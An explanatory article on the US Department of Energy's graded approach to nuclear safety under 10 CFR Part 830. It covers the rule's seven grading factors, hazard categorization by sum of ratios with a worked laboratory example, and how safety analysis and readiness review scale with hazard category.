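# The graded approach: scaling safety rigor to hazard in research organizations

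## What the graded approach is and what it may not be applied to

The graded approach is a rule for deciding how much safety work a hazardous activity needs. An organization that follows it matches the depth of its analysis, the amount of its documentation and the strictness of its controls to the hazard and complexity of the work. The US Department of Energy (DOE) owns nuclear weapons plants and national laboratories and hires contractors to run most of them. It wrote the graded approach into its nuclear safety regulation, Part 830 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations (10 CFR Part 830).

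Such a rule is useful because hazards can differ greatly between rooms in the same laboratory. In one room, a technician may keep a check source on a bench. This is a sealed speck of radioactive material used to confirm that a radiation detector still responds. In another, workers may process plutonium in a line of gloveboxes, which are sealed cabinets with gloves built into the walls. What should the laboratory have to prove about the safety of each room before work starts?

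The curie measures how radioactive a material is, and one curie is 37 billion atomic decays per second. A check source typically contains about a millionth of a curie, while a kilogram of plutonium-239 contains about 62 curies. The rem measures the dose a person receives, weighted for the biological harm that each kind of radiation does. An average American receives roughly 0.6 rem a year, mostly from natural sources and medical scans. To judge whether the public is adequately protected from accidents, the Department of Energy uses a benchmark of 25 rem, called the "evaluation guideline". Curies do not convert into rem at a fixed rate. Plutonium, for example, does little harm through the skin but a great deal in the lungs, so the dose depends on how much of it gets into the air and who breathes it.

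A technician using a check source does not have to prove anything under Part 830. The preamble to the Department of Energy's interim rule, *Nuclear Safety Management* (2000), explains that such uses involve too little radioactive material to count as a nuclear facility, though separate radiation protection rules may still apply. If a plutonium line holds enough material to fall into one of DOE's three hazard categories, the contractor must write a documented safety analysis, which identifies the hazards and possible accidents and derives the controls. The analysis and controls together form the safety basis. According to eCFR's *DOE approval of safety basis*, the contractor may not begin operating a new facility until DOE has issued a report approving its safety basis. Most work falls between these two cases, where some proof is clearly required but people can reasonably disagree about how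 much.

### The seven factors

DOE's definition is in section 830.3. In the text that FindLaw reproduces, the graded approach is the process of ensuring that the "level of analysis, documentation, and actions" a contractor uses to comply with a requirement is commensurate with seven things:

1. The relative importance to safety, safeguards and security. Safeguards are the measures that account for nuclear material and protect it from theft or diversion. A fan that keeps plutonium dust out of a corridor matters more here than the fan in the cafeteria.
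2. The magnitude of any hazard involved.
3. The life cycle stage of the facility. A building that workers are about to dismantle does not need a full account of its original design, but it does need good information for the dismantling.
4. The programmatic mission of the facility, meaning the job DOE wants it to do.
5. The particular characteristics of the facility. Operators in a research laboratory and operators on a production line need different training.
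6. The relative importance of radiological and nonradiological hazards. Uranium hexafluoride, for instance, can injure people chemically well before its radioactivity becomes the main concern.
7. Any other relevant factor.

The first two factors sound alike but differ. The Department of Energy's *Graded Approach*, guidance from the 1990s, explained the first as "risk", which includes how likely an accident is. Section 830.3 defines a hazard as a source of danger, regardless of how likely or credible an accident is or whether anything would soften the consequences. The plutonium is therefore as large a hazard when the ventilation works as when it fails. A contractor with excellent controls can cite low risk under the first factor but cannot use those controls to reduce the second.

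DOE gives the factors no weights and offers no formula for combining them. It acknowledged in the same guidance that there was "no cookbook procedure" and left the contractor, which knows the facility in detail, to use its best judgment and propose a method to DOE. Contractors still seem to want more help. *DOE O 414.1D Graded Approach Terminology* (2021), a software quality paper from the DOE contractor group EFCOG, asked the group's members to share their procedures and templates so that sites could put the definition into practice.

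### Grading as a duty

Under Section 830.7, a contractor "must use a graded approach" where appropriate, document the basis for it and submit that documentation to DOE (CustomsMobile, *Graded approach*, as of February 2026). On a literal reading, a contractor that applied maximum rigor everywhere would not be complying.

Because the grading must be documented, it can be challenged. When contractors asked where to put the justification, DOE replied in its final rule, *Nuclear Safety Management* (January 2001), that it expected the justification to appear in whatever document used the grading. The official who approves that document would also review the grading. The same notice confirmed that grading applies to quality assurance and to the documented safety analysis.

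This review may not always happen. Under the Department of Energy's current order, *Quality Assurance* (2026), which DOE approved in August 2026, a contractor submits the basis for its grading as part of its quality program, and the program counts as approved after 30 days if DOE has neither approved nor rejected it. The previous order, *Quality Assurance* (2024), allowed 90 days. A poorly reasoned grade can therefore take effect because a reviewer was too busy to assess the program in time. Contractors may apply less rigor in meeting a requirement, but the new order still prohibits them from using grading to "negate any applicable requirements".

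### Where grading stops

Section 830.7 bars contractors from using the graded approach in carrying out technical safety requirements or in the unreviewed safety question process. Technical safety requirements are the binding limits and actions for running a facility safely. The unreviewed safety question process is the check on whether a change, experiment or discovery might fall outside the analysis that DOE approved. DOE had already called grading "not appropriate" for both in the preamble to the October 2000 interim rule, but the rule itself did not state the ban. DOE added it in January 2001 after commenters asked where grading applied.

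DOE reasoned that technical safety requirements already state the limits and actions that specific situations call for, so a contractor cannot cite the graded approach to justify different ones. Grading has also already shaped the safety analysis from which the limits come. If the analysis supports a ceiling of two kilograms of plutonium in a glovebox, for example, a contractor that treats the ceiling as flexible because the work is low-hazard is applying the graded approach a second time. Under the Department of Energy's *Implementation Guide for Use in Addressing Unreviewed Safety Question Requirements* (2022), any change to a technical safety requirement, even a temporary one, needs DOE's approval, so contractors cannot authorize departures themselves.

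The other exclusion makes sense given the purpose of the process, which is to let a contractor make changes and run tests without asking DOE first, provided they leave the safety basis intact. According to the 2022 guide, a significant part of the process is determining whether DOE or the contractor has authority to approve a change. If contractors could grade that step, they would decide how carefully to check whether a change exceeded their own authority.

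Grading how deeply to analyze a change is different from grading whether to ask about it at all. *Implementing the Unreviewed Safety Question (USQ) Process for Nuclear Facilities* (2007), a procedure from DOE's Sandia National Laboratories, separates the two. Sandia staff first determine whether a change is safe through a separate safety analysis, which can be brief for a trivial change and long for a serious one. In either case, they then use the USQ process to check whether the change still fits what DOE approved.

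Grading the question itself would be a mistake because small changes can matter for reasons that only become clear on examination. DOE's guide gives the example of rerouting a drinking-water pipe. The pipe holds nothing radioactive, so a contractor grading by hazard would approve the change without examining it. But if the new route runs above the electrical cabinet that controls safety motors, a leak becomes a new way for the safety equipment to fail.

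The ban is less absolute in practice than it sounds. A contractor's procedure may screen some changes out of detailed review, but DOE must first approve the procedure, so the contractor does not set the screening criteria case by case. A larger gap is that the process applies only to facilities in Hazard Categories 1, 2 and 3. If a contractor wrongly places a facility below Category 3, the process is not required there, so the ban on grading it has no effect.

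### Whether the mission can lower the rigor

The fourth factor, mission, is the most open to abuse. An organization under pressure to deliver could argue that an urgent mission calls for a quicker analysis. The definition doesn't rule this out, because "commensurate with" the mission could mean more rigor or less.

Under the 1990s guidance, mission considerations could add rigor but "cannot be used to reduce" it. Its example was a circulating pump that does little for safety but that the facility cannot run without. DOE and the contractor might agree to maintain the pump more strictly than safety alone would justify, because DOE, as the owner, wants to protect its equipment and its program. They could not argue that a program was too important to slow down for safety work.

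That guidance is no longer in force. DOE cancelled the parent standard, *Preparation, Review, and Approval of Implementation Plans for Nuclear Safety Requirements* (1995), in July 2013, according to its archive page. The 2026 quality assurance order repeats the mission factor without the one-way restriction. Contractors must still carry out Part 830 in a way that gives reasonable assurance of adequate protection. That minimum is weaker than the one-way restriction, because a contractor well above it could cite its mission as a reason to relax its safety measures.

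The old reading still seems right. If a mission makes a facility safer because it uses less material or will last only a few months, the hazard and life cycle factors already account for that. The mission factor would add only urgency or prestige as reasons for less rigor, and neither reduces the harm to a worker who inhales plutonium.

### Who proposes, who approves and who advises

The contractor analyzes the hazards, proposes the grading, writes down the reasons and operates within the limits. A Department of Energy (DOE) official decides whether to accept the result. DOE's current order on nuclear facilities, *Facility Safety* (2026), gives this job to a Safety Basis Approval Authority, who reviews and approves the safety basis documents. DOE can also impose civil penalties on contractors that break the nuclear safety rules. According to the policy appendix to the rule, on CustomsMobile,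 the documented safety analysis must cover chemical and other nonradiological hazards too, but penalties apply only to violations related to nuclear safety.

An obvious weakness of this arrangement is that DOE both wants the work done and approves its safety. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, an independent federal body, reviews DOE's defense nuclear sites from outside. The Board can influence DOE through recommendations but cannot give it orders, so its influence depends on DOE's willingness to respond. In April 1996, for example, the Department of Energy (1996) sent the Board a plan for meeting its Recommendation 95-2 on safety management, which called for building work planning into management at every level. In November 2022, the Secretary of Energy wrote to the Board about what contractors should do when a new study finds a greater earthquake hazard than their safety analysis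 assumed. Three months later, the department turned the letter into guidance for contractors, the Department of Energy's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2023).

### Where the rule came from

The Department of Energy (2020) traces Part 830 to assessments by the National Academy of Sciences, its own efforts to improve safety, and the Price-Anderson Amendments Act of 1988, which authorizes DOE's penalties for nuclear safety violations. DOE proposed the rule in December 1991. In 1992, while the proposal was pending, it issued Order 5480.23, on safety analysis reports, and a companion standard, DOE-STD-1027-92, which contains the method for sorting facilities into hazard categories.

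The Department of Energy (DOE) made the general provisions and the quality assurance requirements final in April 1994. The definition of the graded approach then had six factors, and DOE added a seventh, the comparison of radiological and nonradiological hazards, in October 2000. DOE's online glossary entry, *Graded Approach*, still lists the six-factor version beside the current one. The October 2000 rule also introduced the safety basis requirements, a year after the General Accounting Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, had urged DOE to finish its enforceable nuclear safety rules. The January 2001 rule added the two exclusions.

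DOE next amended the rule in 2020. It stopped approving each contractor's annual update of the safety analysis, reasoning that it should approve changes when contractors propose them. Commenters objected that this would increase reliance on the unreviewed safety question process, which contractors may not grade. DOE agreed and said that was the intention. It also removed one of the tests for an unreviewed safety question, whether a change could reduce a "margin of safety", calling the test vague and of no safety benefit.

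The rule looks secure for the moment. In May 2026 DOE proposed expiry dates for many of its regulations but left out Part 830. DOE's reason, given in *Zero-Based Regulating* (2026), is mostly about liability. The rule underpins the Price-Anderson system, which covers contractors and compensates people injured in a nuclear incident, and DOE fears it could not hire contractors without that cover.

The principle is also used outside the United States. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) requires safety measures to be proportionate to the radiation risks of a facility or activity, and it expects regulators to allocate their own staff and money in the same way. However, the IAEA's *Application of a Graded Approach in Regulating Nuclear Installations* (2021) reported that member states were still struggling to grade in a systematic and documented way, and that most of the agency's peer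 reviews of national regulators had produced recommendations or suggestions on the subject.

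## How a nuclear facility gets its hazard category

A contractor needs to know a facility's hazard category to tell which parts of Part 830 apply to it. The category depends on how far serious harm could reach. An accident at a Hazard Category 1 (HC-1) facility could have significant consequences off the site. At a Hazard Category 2 (HC-2) facility, the consequences could reach other parts of the site, and at a Hazard Category 3 (HC-3) facility, only the immediate surroundings. A facility with less potential for harm is Below HC-3, and its contractor does not need a safety basis under Part 830.

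"Significant" is open to dispute, so the Department of Energy (DOE) translated most of these definitions into quantities of radioactive material. *Hazard Categorization of DOE Nuclear Facilities* (2018), usually called DOE-STD-1027-2018, describes the procedure. Part 830 cites the 1992 edition. DOE regards the new edition as the same method with better data, but the staff of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board disagreed in part, in a report that Summers (2021), then the board's acting chairman, sent to the Secretary of Energy.

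HC-1 is for the largest reactors, generally those designed to produce at least 20 megawatts of heat, and for any other facility that a senior DOE program official assigns to it. No quantity of material puts a facility in this category. Smaller reactors go straight into HC-2. For all other facilities, the contractor has to inventory the material they hold.

### Work that never enters the procedure

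The rule does not cover accelerators, however much radioactive material they contain, because Part 830's definition of a nuclear facility excludes them. It also excludes activities that involve only incidental use of radioactive material or radiation. DOE's examples are check and calibration sources, radioactive sources in research and analytical laboratories, electron microscopes and X-ray machines. Part 830 separately exempts some work that other regulators handle, such as activities under a Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) license.

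A contractor establishes that a facility is Below HC-3 by adding up its inventory and finding it small, and then has to keep it small. Accelerators differ in that no inventory calculation is required. Other safety requirements can still apply to them, and Sandia National Laboratories has separate safety basis instructions for accelerators, as Bange notes in *Policy Procedures* (2018).

The exemption for incidental use is probably narrower than the examples make it look. A laboratory that mainly processes large amounts of radioactive material would find it hard to call that use incidental.

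### The initial screening

DOE intends the initial categorization to be quick, so that a facility manager can find the likely category without detailed calculations. The contractor therefore considers only the amount of material and ignores its form, its location, how easily it disperses and what nearby energy sources might disturb it.

The contractor first decides what counts as one facility. At Sandia, this can be a building, plant, storage unit, laboratory or test range, as long as it is within an area with controlled access. A wider boundary includes more material, which can raise the hazard category.

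The contractor may divide a facility into segments and categorize each one separately, provided an accident in one segment cannot draw in material from another. At the screening stage DOE sets four conditions:

- The segments are physically separate, for example in different buildings.
- They respond to accidents independently of each other.
- They share no ventilation system or process piping.
- A fire in one structure cannot cause the other to fail.

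Two buildings that share an exhaust stack can still be categorized separately if each has its own ventilation system upstream and a simple analysis shows that the systems are independent. This holds even if their plumes could mix outdoors after an earthquake. Categorizing rooms within a single building separately usually requires a formal analysis, which has to wait for the final categorization.

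If the amount of material varies, the contractor uses the highest amount. Under Sandia's procedure, this is the maximum either present or authorized (Bange, 2018, *MN471017_Appendices NF-01, Safety Basis Manual*). The laboratory must then create an inventory control to protect the category it has claimed. If a facility has a low category because it has committed to holding very little material, it must be able to show that it stays within that limit.

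**Removing what DOE allows.** The contractor may leave certain items out of the count because their packaging or design makes a release unlikely.

Sealed sources qualify if they meet one of several recognized test specifications, such as the federal transport rules for "special form" material. The contractor needs a source control program, records showing that each source still meets its specification, and procedures for handling leaks. A source past its analyzed working life no longer qualifies.

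Material in Type B packages, which are shipping containers designed to survive severe accidents, also does not count toward the total. The packages must remain closed, have a current certificate and contain only what the certificate authorizes. Certain commercial products, such as smoke detectors, are also exempt unless somebody has altered them, for example by removing the radioactive source.

At DOE facilities with hazards that a capsule or package was not designed to withstand, the contractor puts the material inside back in the count. The contractor may exclude it later only if a hazard analysis shows that the container would survive.

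**Computing the sum of ratios.** Each radioactive material has a threshold quantity for HC-3 and a larger one for HC-2. The contractor divides the amount of each material by its threshold and adds the results:

sum of ratios = (quantity of A ÷ threshold for A) + (quantity of B ÷ threshold for B) + ...

The sum is necessary because a facility could hold 90 percent of the threshold for each of ten materials, giving a sum of 9, without exceeding any single threshold. Sandia's staff calculate the sum with the HC-3 thresholds first. If it is below 1, the facility is Below HC-3. If it reaches 1, they repeat the calculation with the HC-2 thresholds to find out whether the facility is HC-3 or HC-2.

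Fissile materials can sustain a nuclear chain reaction if enough of them comes together in the wrong arrangement. This accident, called a criticality, can give people nearby a severe dose of radiation within moments. Whether it happens depends far more on the material's mass and geometry than on how radioactive it was beforehand. The limits for mixtures with water are 450 grams of plutonium-239, 500 grams of uranium-233 and 700 grams of uranium-235. A facility that exceeds any of these limits goes into HC-2 unless the contractor can rule out a criticality.

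The potential for a chain reaction has to be checked separately from the sum of ratios. Uranium-235, for example, is so weakly radioactive that its HC-3 threshold is 6.7 metric tons. A building could hold thousands of times the mass needed for a chain reaction and still have a sum of ratios below 1.

The exclusions for sealed sources, Type B packages and commercial products do not apply when assessing the potential for a criticality. The Department of Energy (2007) said this in guidance to contractors after the Board complained that sites were interpreting the standard differently. A steel capsule can keep plutonium out of the air, but neutrons pass through it easily, so the plutonium inside still counts toward a criticality.

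To rule out a criticality, the contractor can argue that the segments are too far apart or that the nature of the process prevents one. It may rely on the chemistry, physics and distribution of the material, and on limits on what enters the facility and what kinds of work take place there. It may not rely on any other engineered or administrative controls inside the facility. The initial category is the higher of the two categories given by the sum of ratios and the fissile check.

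### Where the thresholds come from

DOE derived each threshold by imagining a simple accident and calculating how much material a building would have to contain for a person outside to receive a given dose. That dose is 1 rem at just under 300 meters for HC-2 and 10 rem at 30 meters for HC-3. DOE uses these doses to sort facilities, and the 25-rem evaluation guideline is a separate, later test.

For HC-2 the calculation is short enough to do by hand. Take one curie of plutonium-239:

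1. One curie is 3.7 × 10¹⁰ becquerels (Bq), or decays per second.
2. The release fraction is 0.001, so the accident puts 3.7 × 10⁷ Bq into the air as particles small enough to inhale.
3. The wind dilutes the plume. The dispersion factor is 0.0001 seconds per cubic meter, which gives 3,700 Bq·s/m³. This is the concentration where the person is standing, added up over the time the plume takes to pass.
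4. The person breathes 0.00033333 cubic meters per second, or 20 liters a minute, and so inhales about 1.23 Bq.
5. The dose coefficient for inhaled plutonium-239 is about 0.00012 sieverts per becquerel. The dose is therefore 0.000148 sieverts, and since one sievert is 100 rem, that is 0.0148 rem.

If one curie gives 0.0148 rem, it takes 1 ÷ 0.0148, or about 67.6 curies, to give 1 rem. In one line, with Q as the quantity in curies:

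1 rem = Q × (3.7 × 10¹⁰) × 0.001 × 0.0001 × 0.00033333 × 0.00012 × 100

The full formula also includes the dose from radiation emitted by the passing cloud, but this is negligible for plutonium. The threshold of 67.6 curies is about 1.09 kilograms, more than twice the 450-gram criticality limit, so it matters only in a facility that has already ruled out a criticality.

The breathing rate is an average for light work, based on two and a half hours of sitting and five and a half of light exercise, but the dose coefficient is conservative. DOE takes it from the tables of the International Commission on Radiological Protection and, as Summers explains, picks the chemical form that does the most harm once inhaled. The plutonium in a particular building may be in a less harmful form.

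The release fraction is more of a compromise. DOE simplified a longer list from the NRC into four groups for HC-2: 1.0 for gases, 0.5 for highly volatile or combustible materials, 0.01 for semi-volatile ones and 0.001 for all other solids, powders and liquids. DOE acknowledges that some accidents with powders and liquids can release much more than a thousandth of the material, but reasons that no single event is likely to affect everything in a building, so 0.001 is a reasonable average. In its 2007 guidance, DOE reported that a working group had checked the figure against descriptions of various facilities and found it appropriate for typical processing and storage.

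DOE also relaxed the assumptions about distance and weather. The NRC had calculated the dose at 100 meters in very still air, because people live that close to many of its licensees. DOE's sites are usually much larger, so DOE calculated the dose at just under 300 meters. It also assumed a wind of 4.5 meters per second, which dilutes the plume more and raises the thresholds.

The HC-3 thresholds come from a model that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) built for reporting accidental releases. According to the Department of Energy's 1992 standard, the department's senior nuclear managers chose the 10-rem dose at a meeting on October 26 of that year. They took it from the EPA's value for protecting workers who re-enter a facility after an incident.

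The model considers five ways in which a person might receive the dose:

- breathing the plume 30 meters downwind for the whole release;
- spending a day 30 meters from an unshielded source;
- eating vegetables from a contaminated crop every day for 60 days;
- drinking contaminated groundwater for nine days;
- standing in a cloud of radioactive inert gas.

DOE calculates a quantity for each route that applies and uses the smallest as the threshold.

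For plutonium-239, the smallest value is the one for inhalation, 2.38 curies or about 38 grams. The HC-2 threshold is 28 times larger, even though the permitted dose for HC-3 is ten times higher. The HC-3 calculation assumes exposure at 30 meters and a slower wind, which makes the plume about 720 times more concentrated. It also uses dose coefficients for workers, which for plutonium are about 40 percent of those for the public. Multiplying 720 by 0.4 and dividing by 10 gives about 29, close to the actual ratio of 28.

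The thresholds vary widely by material. A facility can hold 16,000 curies of tritium before it reaches HC-3, but only 0.18 curies of actinium-227. Few contractors should have to calculate thresholds themselves, because Oak Ridge National Laboratory did so for more than 1,250 radioactive materials in *Calculation of Hazard Category 2/3 Threshold Quantities Using Contemporary Dosimetric Data* (2017), in preparation for the new standard.

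### A laboratory near the line

A hypothetical laboratory makes radioactive compounds for other DOE sites. It keeps cobalt-60, a strong source of gamma rays, for irradiating samples. It also works with phosphorus-32 and carbon-14, which chemists attach to molecules to trace them. Processing these materials is the laboratory's main business, so the exemption for incidental use does not apply. The contractor begins by counting all the radioactive material in the laboratory.

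| Material | Held (Ci) | HC-3 threshold (Ci) | Ratio | Route that sets the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cobalt-60 | 100 | 290 | 0.345 | Gamma rays from an unshielded source |
| Phosphorus-32 | 4 | 11.3 | 0.354 | Contaminated vegetables |
| Carbon-14 | 100 | 385 | 0.260 | Inhalation |
| **Total** | | | **0.959** | |

The total is about 0.96, so the laboratory is Below HC-3. It also contains no fissile material.

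If the chemists add one more curie of phosphorus-32, about 3.5 millionths of a gram, the phosphorus ratio rises to 0.442 and the total to 1.05. The laboratory is then HC-3 and needs a documented safety analysis. It is still far below HC-2, where the thresholds are so much higher that the ratios for the same inventory total 0.002.

Phosphorus-32 has a half-life of about two weeks, so decay alone would bring the total back under 1 within three days of the delivery. The category would stay the same, because the contractor must base it on the maximum inventory. The laboratory could stay Below HC-3 by ordering smaller batches more often, and the inventory control would have to enforce that.

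The total adds a dose from standing near cobalt for a day to a dose from eating vegetables for two months, though no single person is likely to receive both. It therefore overstates the facility's hazard, which is a sensible bias for a screening step.

One way for the laboratory to keep the extra curie and still be Below HC-3 is to exclude the cobalt. If all 100 curies are in sealed sources that meet the test specifications, the contractor may drop them from the sum, and the total falls from 1.05 to 0.70.

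DOE asks contractors to pay special attention to any excluded source that would change the facility's category if it broke open, as the cobalt would. If a capsule leaked and the contractor could not fix it promptly, the laboratory might have to be recategorized as HC-3. The exclusion is also a slightly odd fit for cobalt because its threshold is based on gamma rays, which pass through a sealed capsule. DOE's radiation protection rules cover that exposure separately.

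Moving the cobalt to another building could have the same effect. If the two segments met all four conditions for separation, their sums would be 0.34 and 0.70.

### Looking at the actual accident

The facility could also fall back below the threshold if the phosphorus would escape less easily than the threshold assumes. That argument depends on the material's form, so it belongs in the final categorization, which uses a hazard analysis of the actual facility.

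The analyst identifies the radioactive materials and where they are, then looks for sources of energy that could disturb them, including chemical ones. Ordinary workplace hazards matter only if they could start or worsen a release. For example, the analyst can ignore the risk of a shock from a wall socket, but not the risk that its wiring starts a fire beside phosphorus. The analyst also considers earthquakes, storms and accidents at neighboring facilities.

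For each possible accident, the analyst estimates how much material it could affect and what fraction would become airborne in particles small enough to breathe. DOE publishes a handbook of experimental values for this. Contractors should use its upper estimates unless they can justify other values.

#### Why the controls do not count

DOE requires the analyst to assess each accident "unmitigated", which means assuming that the preventive and protective controls are absent. The analyst therefore leaves out sprinklers and filtered ventilation, even though the laboratory has them.

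A facility's category determines how much analysis it gets, and that analysis identifies which controls matter and how reliable they must be. If a contractor could use its filters to justify categorizing a facility as Below HC-3, the facility would no longer need the documented safety analysis that would have examined those filters. Part 830 would then not require anyone to keep the filters at the standard assumed in the categorization. The rule's definition of a hazard also excludes controls.

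An unmitigated accident must still be physically possible. Leaving ventilation out of the scenario does not turn a liquid spill into a cloud of gas. Bange explains that Sandia's procedure also lets the analyst keep a safety feature that is physically necessary for the accident to occur. For example, a tank has to hold pressure before it can burst, so the analyst may assume that its walls are sound up to that point.

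The only control the method requires is a limit on the amount of material in the inventory, because the method divides that limit by the threshold.

#### Why one in a million is not a cutoff

Engineers often set aside accidents that they expect less than once in a million years. DOE's standard rejects this as an absolute cutoff when an operational accident is physically possible. It gives two acceptable grounds for leaving such an accident out:

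- The accident would take a long sequence of unlikely human actions or errors that nobody has any reason to commit. The analyst has to consider a wide range of motives, short of an intent to cause harm.
- There is a convincing argument from physical laws that the accident cannot happen. The argument may not depend on the facility's safety features or administrative controls.

The standard does not explain the objection to the cutoff, but an example suggests a good reason for it. If the laboratory expects a serious fire once in a hundred years, and its sprinklers and the fire door protecting the phosphorus each fail one time in a hundred, the phosphorus would burn once in a million years. A contractor that dismissed the fire on this basis would have counted the sprinklers and the door, which are controls, in an analysis that is supposed to leave controls out.

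The multiplication also assumes that the sprinklers and the door fail independently. A single neglected maintenance contract could disable both, and the true figure might then be closer to one in ten thousand. No laboratory has operated long enough to check a one-in-a-million claim against its own records. A complicated facility may also have hundreds of possible accidents. If an analyst dismissed 200 of them at one in a million each, their combined chance could be as high as one in 5,000 a year.

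The standard requires accidents to be assessed without controls, but it only recommends the cutoff. It uses "shall" for the first rule and "should" for the second, which in DOE's usage marks a recommendation.

#### Adjusting the threshold

With the fire in the analysis, the contractor can return to the phosphorus. The HC-3 threshold of 11.3 curies assumes a release fraction of 0.5, because pure phosphorus burns readily. Research laboratories normally use phosphorus-32 in solution, and DOE accepts that a much lower fraction may then be appropriate. The adjustment is a simple proportion:

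revised threshold = original threshold × (original release fraction ÷ revised release fraction)

If the contractor can justify treating the solution as semi-volatile, with a release fraction of 0.01, the threshold rises to 11.3 × (0.5 ÷ 0.01), or 565 curies. The standard's own phosphorus-32 example gives 600 curies because it starts from 12 curies rather than 11.3. The 12 appears to be left over from the 1992 edition, whose thresholds Clow, Elder and colleagues (1995) list in *Table of DOE-STD-1027-92 Hazard Category 3 Threshold Quantities*.

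Five curies divided by 565 is about 0.009. With the cobalt back in the sum, the laboratory's total is now 0.61.

This result holds only if no other route of exposure gives a lower threshold. The release fraction affects doses from inhalation and food but not from direct exposure, so the contractor has to compare the revised threshold with the direct exposure value and use the lower one. The contractor should also check drinking water. The margin here is large, because the laboratory stays Below HC-3 as long as the phosphorus threshold is above about 13 curies.

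The contractor could not use the same argument for the cobalt. Direct exposure sets its threshold, and there is no release fraction to adjust.

Adjustments can also raise a category. Suppose a facility holds 30 grams of plutonium-239, about 80 percent of the HC-3 threshold, and uses it in experiments with explosives. If an explosion could release ten times the assumed fraction, the threshold falls from 38 grams to 3.8 and the sum rises to nearly 8. But under the standard, a facility initially screened as Below HC-3 does not go on to a final categorization, so this calculation might never happen. Sandia's procedure requires a final categorization for those facilities too.

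### Who approves the result

DOE must review and approve a downgrade to Below HC-3. The contractor should describe the facility and its authorized work, explain the hazard analysis, give the initial and final results, and list the assumptions behind them, but does not have to write a full documented safety analysis.

The amount of outside review therefore depends on how the invented laboratory gets below the HC-3 threshold. If it relies on the phosphorus being in solution, it starts as HC-3 and needs DOE to approve the downgrade. If it excludes the cobalt during the initial screening, it is never categorized as HC-3, so the standard's approval requirement for downgrades does not apply. At Sandia, the laboratory's own safety basis authority approves the paperwork for facilities categorized as Below HC-3, while DOE's field office approves it for HC-2 and HC-3 facilities.

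After a downgrade, the contractor has to keep the assumptions behind it true. The standard lists changes that could invalidate them, including new activities, more material, a different chemical form, new energy sources and changes in a neighboring facility. If the chemists began drying their phosphorus solution into a powder, the laboratory might have to work out its category again even if it still held the same five curies.

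## Matching analysis and controls to the category

Requirements increase most at the bottom of the scale. A contractor whose facility moves from Below HC-3 to HC-3 has to produce a safety basis and get DOE to approve it. A move from HC-3 to HC-2 usually requires deeper analysis and may require more of the building's equipment to meet nuclear safety standards, but it adds no new kind of document.

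| Requirement | HC-1 and HC-2 | HC-3 | Below HC-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documented safety analysis | Yes, often long and quantitative | Yes, but DOE accepts a simplified version | No |
| Technical safety requirements | Yes | Yes, often mainly inventory limits and safety programs | No |
| Unreviewed safety question process | Yes | Yes | No |
| DOE approval of the safety basis | Yes | Yes | No, though DOE must approve a downgrade from HC-3 |
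| Formal readiness review | Yes, for startups and substantial changes | Yes, for startups and substantial changes | Not normally |
| Quality assurance program | Yes | Yes | Yes |

All of these come from Part 830 except the readiness review, which DOE requires under a separate order.

### The documented safety analysis

DOE requires the analysis to cover normal operation as well as accidents, and to define the programs that keep the facility safe from day to day, such as maintenance, training and fire protection. A facility with enough fissile material for a criticality also needs a criticality safety program. The contractor must do all this "as appropriate for the complexities and hazards" of the facility, which allows grading.

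DOE's *Appendix A to Subpart B to Part 830* lists accepted analysis methods that contractors can use in Table 1 (Table 2 in older editions). A contractor that uses one of them needs DOE to approve only the finished analysis, not the method. For a reactor, the accepted method is a Nuclear Regulatory Commission guide written for power plants. For most other facilities, it is DOE-STD-3009. Contractors may use different standards for a facility that is about to close, and there are separate methods for nuclear explosives and for transport.

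Only one of the table's ten entries depends on the hazard category. At an HC-3 facility that is not a reactor, the contractor may use four chapters of DOE-STD-3009 in simplified form. The result is a basic description of the facility, a qualitative hazard analysis, and a list of controls with the reasons for them. In a qualitative analysis, the analyst can rank accidents as, say, minor or serious without calculating a dose for each. DOE expects the controls to be mostly inventory limits and safety programs, which makes sense for a facility that is in HC-3 because it holds little material.

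An analysis can follow an accepted method and still be inadequate. In *Recommendation 2023-01* (Federal Register, 2024), the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board found that Los Alamos National Laboratory's analysis for moving nuclear material around its site was inadequate, although DOE had approved it as following an accepted method.

At HC-2 the analyst more often must calculate doses. If an unmitigated accident could give the public a dose that approaches or exceeds the 25-rem evaluation guideline, the contractor must designate the equipment that prevents or limits it as "safety class". Equipment that mainly protects workers, or that adds an important extra layer of defense, is "safety significant". The contractor must then define what the equipment has to do and how well, and the technical safety requirements set out what operators do when it fails.

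These designations can be expensive. DNFSB (2025) staff reported that many projects to improve safety equipment at Los Alamos's Plutonium Facility, an HC-2 building, were running late, partly because funding was inconsistent.

### Choosing how to look for accidents

Contractors also match the technique they use to find possible accidents to the level of hazard. A what-if checklist is one of the simplest techniques. A few people who know the work go through a list of common hazards and ask questions such as "What if the exhaust fan stops?" They write down the consequences and controls for each. For a simple operation, this can take an afternoon.

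A hazard and operability study is much more systematic. The team divides a process into short sections and lists the parameters that matter in each, such as flow, temperature and pressure. It then pairs each parameter with a fixed set of guide words, such as "no", "more", "less" and "reverse". For each physically possible combination, the team records the causes, the consequences and the existing safeguards.

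Suppose a tube carries acid from a bottle outside a glovebox into a tank of dissolved plutonium inside it. People asking what-if questions would probably think of too much acid or a leaking tube, but they might not think of "reverse flow", in which plutonium solution siphons back through the tube into the bottle. The guide words require the team to consider it. But even four guide words applied to four properties give 16 combinations for this one tube, so a study of a large process can take weeks.

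The contractors' group EFCOG covers buildings that do not need a safety basis under Part 830 in its 2021 paper *Management and Control of Less Than Hazard Category-3 Nuclear (Radiological), Non-Nuclear*. The paper recommends choosing the analysis technique based on the hazards, the events that could start an accident and the complexity of the process, preferably starting with a broad technique and adding others where necessary. The hazard category is therefore only a rough guide to the right technique. A warehouse of waste drums could be HC-2 and still need little more than what-if questions, because little happens there. A small chemical process in a lower category could justify a full hazard and operability study.

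### Checking that the facility is ready

DOE Order 425.1D requires a readiness review before a nuclear facility starts up or restarts, because an approved safety analysis does not show that operators know the procedures or that the alarms work. The most demanding type is an operational readiness review, which a contractor team carries out first and a federal team then repeats. Smaller changes may need only a readiness assessment, which can be as short as a checklist. Reviewers sort their findings into "pre-start" problems, which the contractor must fix before work begins, and "post-start" problems, which it can fix afterward.

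Contractors and DOE sometimes disagree about whether work needs a review. In 2022 Triad National Security, the contractor that runs Los Alamos, planned to process a large quantity of heat-source plutonium, which is used to power spacecraft. According to DNFSB, Triad considered this similar enough to existing work to skip the readiness process. The local field office of the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of DOE responsible for nuclear weapons, decided that the work was new and required a limited review.

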